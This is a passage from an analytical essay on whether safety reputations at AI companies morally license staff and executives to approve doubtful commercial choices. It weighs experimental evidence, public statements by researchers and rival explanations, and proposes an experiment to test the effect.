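3. The comfort changes what they decide, even though money and competition already push them the same way.
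4. The choice is self-serving, and not a sound way to pursue the company's mission.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 24% confident in the whole argument (0.7⁴). The premises may also hold for one executive but not for her colleague.

### Taking credit for the company's record

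Perkins and colleagues found that people felt more moral when they imagined running a company with a good social record. Real employees know much more about their company, and some see its reputation as separate from their own.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, studied AI risk for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, before he left to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he wrote that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. A safety credential therefore made his choice easier. Licensing would have meant using that credential to judge himself, but he used it to predict what the company would do, which is an ordinary reason to prefer one employer to another.

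He seems to have resisted doing that. He gave a double-digit probability that this technology destroys humanity's future, and said that Anthropic might play an important role in the disaster. He wrote that everyone who chooses to work there "should face this fact directly", and he didn't intend to defend whatever the company did.

Carlsmith may be unusual. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, which he considered lucky because people tend to absorb the opinions of those around them. A graduate in her first job has fewer settled views to rely on. She also doesn't need the company's good deeds to feel licensed, because she can count her own decision to work for the careful company as a good deed. That decision may have required little sacrifice. One commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Monin and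 Miller's point about easy good deeds applies here, since taking a well-paid job at a respected company is weak evidence of what she would give up for safety.

A safety record can license people who believe in it, whether or not it deserves their belief. Outsiders such as Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, object that the record isn't real, and criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. But even an employee who resigned in protest in September 2026 called the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The premise is therefore plausible for many staff, and more so for founders, who did some of the good deeds themselves.

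### Comfort or discomfort

Jacob Coxon, the employee who resigned, was a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for three years. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that he and others there do worry about this, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Carlsmith said part of him felt "heavier" about his new job because he thought humanity was not ready for the work it involved.

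These people don't sound comfortable, which counts against the second premise. The replications in which a good deed led to more good deeds or made no difference also count against it.

Someone can fear what AI will do without feeling guilty about helping to build it, and licensing affects only the guilt. Talking frankly about the danger could even work as a good deed, if it persuades people that they are among the responsible ones. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by asking some staff to write about the risks before they judge a doubtful choice.

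Public statements are also a poor sample of what staff feel, because people who are comfortable with their work have little reason to write at length about their doubts. One critic of the AI companies predicts that employees will adjust their views of themselves to justify whatever the company does, and that those who can't will leave or lose their jobs.

The second part of that prediction could make a company look licensed when nobody in it is. If 40 of 100 employees object to a doubtful choice and half of them resign, the objectors' share falls from 40% to 25% (20 of the remaining 80), although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of staff before and after the choice would show growing acceptance. We would have to follow the same people over time to find out whether the company's record had made anyone more comfortable with the choice.

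The nature of safety work gives the second premise some support. A commenter discussing the essay *Beware safety washing* points out that we can measure a company's carbon emissions or see how it treats its animals, but can't easily say that an AI company is getting safety wrong, because nobody knows the correct approach. Many choices at AI companies are therefore ambiguous, and on the credentials account, a good record can make ambiguous choices in particular look innocent. But Rotella and colleagues' coders found no reliable increase in licensing for ambiguous acts. The second premise has the weakest support of the four because most of the evidence for it comes from experiments that other teams have struggled to repeat.

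### Whether comfort changes the decision

Some critics think the feelings of AI executives hardly matter. They argue that investors and chip suppliers have spent so much on AI that they won't support a company that might withhold a finished model on moral grounds. On this view, a careful company has to pursue profit like any other, or lose the money and chips it needs to stay at the frontier. If they are right, leaders would make the same choices with or without a moral licence.

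Commercial pressure evidently leaves leaders some discretion, since Anthropic put a defence contract at risk and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August 2026. A moral licence could affect how leaders use that discretion.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that people vary in how willing they are to approve a doubtful choice, that their willingness follows a bell curve, and that each person approves if it passes a fixed threshold. A safety credential then raises everyone's willingness by d standard deviations and changes nothing else. If a share p would approve without the credential, the share who approve with it is

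Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d)

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of people below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. When half of people would approve anyway, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero and the formula reduces to Φ(d).

| Share who approve without the credential | With d = 0.18 | With d = 0.31 | With d = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 17% | 22% |
| 50% | 57% | 62% | 69.5% |
| 90% | 93% | 94% | 96% |

The first effect size is the higher of Kuper and Bott's estimates corrected for publication bias, and the second is the average from the first large meta-analysis. The third is Rotella and colleagues' corrected estimate for people who knew someone was watching them. Its interval ran from 0.00 to 0.79, so the 69.5% could be anywhere from 50% to 79%.

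The critics are partly right, because if 90% of a group is already persuaded by money and competition, even the largest of these effects adds only 6 percentage points. But the effect is greatest when opinion is evenly divided.

A board vote can magnify a credential's effect on individual directors. If nine directors each have a 50% chance of approving a proposal and decide independently, a majority approves half the time. If a credential raises each director's chance to 57%, a majority approves about 67% of the time. The majority's chance rises to about 78% if each director's chance is 62%, and to about 89% if it is 69.5%. But real directors talk before they vote, and one respected colleague can change several minds in either direction.

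A more basic problem with applying these numbers to a board is that laboratory effects are measured relative to how much the participants differed from one another, and directors may differ by more or less than students do. Suppose a reminder of a good record moves people's answers by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Among students whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, that is an effect of 0.44, and approval rises from 50% to 67%. Among directors with firmer and more varied opinions, the standard deviation might be 2 points. The same 0.4 points would be an effect of 0.2, and approval would rise from 50% to only 58%.

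The threshold model also assumes that the credential affects everyone equally. It might instead license a few directors strongly and make others stricter. Directors also read briefing papers, take legal advice and may spend weeks on a decision, while the participants in most licensing experiments spent a few minutes on theirs. The table therefore shows what an effect of a given size would do, but we don't know how large the effect is for executives.

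People are also poor judges of what sways them. In the comments under Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company said that their value hardly affected his decisions, and that he didn't notice himself thinking about the shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably doubt him, and said he felt more pressure from his social circle, his stable, high-status job and the appeal of being in the know. If staff can't be sure how much their own shares affect them, they are unlikely to notice a small influence from their company's reputation.

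### Self-serving choice or sound strategy

An executive may approve a commercial choice because she thinks the mission requires it. Carlsmith makes a version of this case for Anthropic as a whole. He argues that a company at the frontier is better placed than others to do some useful things, such as studying the safety of the newest models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

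He doesn't think better medicine or economic growth would justify the current risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. If that is true, revenue is part of the mission, because a company without revenue can't stay at the frontier.

The claim about "someone else" is hard to check and has been weaker at some times than others. Before he co-founded Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued at OpenAI for building a larger language model as fast as possible without releasing it immediately. His colleagues expected another company to do the same soon if they didn't. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, concludes that other companies and investors did not invest heavily in scaling up such models until after ChatGPT. That counts against the argument as people used it in 2019,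 but it is of little help in judging a decision in 2026, when several companies are close to the frontier.

A choice can also be both good for the world and self-serving. One member of the AI safety community thinks that Anthropic was probably right to push the frontier, but that its leaders were either dishonest about whether they would do so or careless in predicting their own behaviour.

One sign of a sincere strategy is that it includes conditions for giving up. In an interview, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, was asked when the company should stop. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether other companies and governments might take a pause seriously and act, or laugh and carry on.

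This is a sensible way to think about consequences, but it leaves the unclear cases to people whose company would lose money by stopping. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any argument for the company that relies on it acting well even when doing so would cripple it commercially.

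A second check is to imagine that a rival benefits instead. Suppose an executive says the mission requires an early release because it is better for a careful company to lead the field. She should then approve of the same early release by a rival she considers equally careful, even if her own company loses customers. If she would approve of it only from her own company, she is using the mission as an excuse to protect that company's position.

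The fourth premise would not hold for many choices, because staying at the frontier can be a reasonable plan for a company with a safety mission. The premise is more convincing for particular decisions that the plan doesn't require.

### Donations and pledges by staff

There appear to be no published experiments on moral licensing among AI company staff. But people in AI safety have applied the term to these staff, in a debate about how staff should make up for any harm their work does.

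The debate began when a safety researcher at OpenAI proposed a pledge for colleagues at AI companies. Signatories would refuse to work on making models more capable, consider whether each safety project was worth doing, and stay in touch with outside critics. Someone else suggested that employees could instead donate part of their salary to safety causes to offset the harm, but noted that there were "moral licensing effects to avoid". The concern was presumably that employees who donated would feel free to do more harm.

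Another participant thought donations to admired causes would give staff a motive to keep earning and to do whatever the company asked. To remove the motive, employees would have to give away almost everything above about $100,000 a year to something they didn't care about.

Anthropic's donation scheme shows how such a motive could arise. An employee commenting on Carlsmith's post said that relatively early staff can donate up to half of their shares, and that the company adds three dollars for every dollar they give. Later staff get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $4 million and pledges half, and the company's match is also in shares. Charities would get $8 million and the employee would keep $2 million. If a safety decision halved the share price, the charities would lose $4 million and the employee would lose $1 million. The employee could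 oppose the decision mostly out of concern for the charities, and having made a generous pledge would make it harder to notice that they also had $1 million of their own at stake.

The charities' loss is a real consequence, and an employee could reasonably weigh it against the benefit of the safety decision, so objecting to the decision isn't necessarily licensing. It is licensing if the employee would have accepted the decision with the same shares and charities at stake but no generosity of their own to feel good about.

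Pledges could instead lead people to act consistently with them. The researcher who proposed the pledge has roughly kept to its terms for five years at OpenAI, although someone willing to do that was probably careful already. One commenter thought the pledge would probably do more good than harm, but warned that it could give signatories another reason to convince themselves their work was harmless. This is close to the credentials account, since "I have pledged to do only good safety work" could make a doubtful project look like good safety work.

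None of these people says that a good record made a doubtful choice easier for them. That is only weak evidence against licensing, because few people would admit to it in public, and on either account someone could be licensed without knowing it.

### Rival explanations

Four other explanations could account for the same commercial choices. They differ from licensing in when a justification appears, how people would phrase it to colleagues, and what companies without safety credentials would do under the same pressure.

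| Explanation | Timing | What people would say in private | Companies without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The record comes up before the choice, and approval rises after a reminder of it | "We've earned this", or "we're careful, so this must be fine" | Less willing to make the choice |
| Incentives alone | Approval follows revenue and rivals' launches, whatever the record | "We need the money" | Just as willing |
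| Sincere strategy | The reason appears in plans written long before, with conditions for stopping | "This keeps us where we can help" | Just as willing if they share the strategy |
| Excuses made afterwards | The record comes up only after the choice | Nothing about the record until someone objects | Just as willing, but with different excuses |
| Leave granted by outsiders | Approval rises when leaders expect critics to be lenient | "People will forgive us for this" | Less willing, because they expect less forgiveness |

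Timing helps to separate licensing from excuses. *Self-Serving Justifications* (Shalvi et al., 2015) distinguishes justifications people find before doing wrong from those they find afterwards. The earlier kind makes the act look excusable, so people expect less damage to their view of themselves as moral. The later kind eases damage they already feel. OpenAI's leaders cited the company's safety record after Jan Leike had resigned and criticised them, so on timing alone their response looks more like an excuse. Internal messages from the months when his team was asking for chips could change that reading.

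What people say in private can suggest that incentives, rather than moral licensing, drive their choices. *AI virtues* (2020) describes how people in business can reframe an ethical decision as purely a business decision, which lets them act against their own standards without guilt. An executive who does this doesn't need a good record to avoid guilt, because she has stopped treating the question as a moral one. One writer recalls a worker at an AI start-up who gave humanity about a 50% chance of extinction from AI. When asked why they worked there, the worker said that in the meantime they got to have a nice house and car. The anecdote is secondhand, but the worker in it claimed no moral credit.

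Coxon's account also fits incentives better than licensing. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of being more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly. He said that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no stake in the company's valuation when he spoke. But he had no direct access to his former colleagues' motives, and people who resign in protest may be the ones moral licensing never affected.

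Some outsiders do ask for leniency. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* is addressed to effective altruists, people in a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It argues that critics may tell safety staff at AI companies that their approach won't work, but shouldn't treat their choice of employer as proof that they aren't serious about safety. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, by contrast, argues that the AI safety community is already too lenient about how these companies limit outside evaluations and report the results. Neither essay establishes that executives count on leniency when they make decisions.

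Data from real companies would make the last column of the table the most useful, but those companies' staff differ from the start. According to the economist John List, in work described by Chicago Booth, a reputation for doing good can attract better employees. A safety-minded company could therefore have more scrupulous staff, while its safety record also makes them feel licensed to act less scrupulously. If the two effects were the same size, its decisions would look like those of a company with neither.

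The explanations can also all be true at once. Competition could supply the motive for a choice, a good record could weaken an executive's hesitation, and lenient outsiders could reduce the penalty for being caught. To learn how much each one contributes, a researcher would need to change one while keeping the others the same.

### An experiment on AI company staff

Researchers could do this by reminding some staff, chosen at random, of their company's safety record before asking all of them to judge realistic choices. An outside team would recruit staff from several AI companies, guarantee their anonymity and register its predictions in advance.

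The team would divide the participants into three groups. One would read a short, true account of something careful the company had done, such as pausing a training run. A control group would read an equally long and flattering account unrelated to safety, perhaps about a popular product. The third group would read a safety commitment the company has yet to fulfill, to test whether thinking about an open promise makes people stricter.

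Everyone would then judge eight choices. In one, a team has promised two weeks of testing but could stop after nine days because a rival launches on Monday. In another, an investor offers badly needed money and wants advance notice of every safety delay. Former safety staff could help write the scenarios so that they resemble decisions people at these companies face. Some choices should be ambiguous and others should plainly break a rule.

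Participants would say whether they approved of each choice, how wrong it was, how comfortable they would feel making it and how harshly outsiders would react. They would also rate how moral they felt. The answers would test the premises separately:

- If reading about the company's safety record doesn't make staff feel more moral than the control group, the first premise is in trouble.
- If they feel more moral but no more comfortable with the doubtful choices, the second premise fails.
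- If they feel more comfortable but approve no more often, the third premise fails.
- For the fourth, their own company would gain from four of the eight choices, and an equally careful rival would gain from the other four. If the reminder raises approval only when their own company gains, the extra approval is self-serving.

The question about wrongness would help distinguish the credits account, in which staff approve the choice more often but still call it wrong, from the credentials account, in which they no longer call it wrong. If the question about outsiders shows that the reminder mainly changes how much criticism staff expect, the more likely explanation is that they feel they have outsiders' permission.

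With one choice per person, the experiment would need about 485 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. Asking each person about eight choices and averaging the answers reduces this number. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the required number is multiplied by (1 + 7 × 0.3)/8, or about 0.39, so roughly 190 people in each group would be enough, or 570 in all. That sample would also be large enough to test whether an effect of 0.18 appears only when the participants' own company gains, because each person judges both kinds of choice.

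The main weakness is the control group, whose members already know that they work for a company with a reputation for safety. The experiment can therefore measure only what a fresh reminder adds. A long-standing reputation might license staff just as much without a reminder, in which case the two groups would give the same answers. Giving staff new information would make a stronger test. For example, if a company had just received a good outside review of its safety work, researchers could tell a random half of the staff a week before the others.

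Approving a hypothetical choice also has no real consequences for the participant. List and Momeni avoided this problem by giving workers a real chance to cheat. A version for AI staff could ask them to check 20 transcripts from a safety test and let them skip any they reported as too garbled to read. The researchers would know that only two were unreadable, so they could count the false reports. But this would measure carelessness that saves the employee effort, whereas a commercially driven choice usually benefits the company.

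Companies may refuse to take part, since a positive result would embarrass them and could interest regulators. Former employees would be easier to recruit, but many left because they disagreed with their company's choices. Any one company has too few directors to study this way, so researchers would have to recruit them from many firms, including some outside AI.

A null result would still be informative. With 190 people in each group and the same correlation between answers, the experiment would estimate the effect to within about 0.13 standard deviations. An estimate of zero would be hard to reconcile with a reminder effect as large as 0.18, but it would be compatible with an effect of 0.10.
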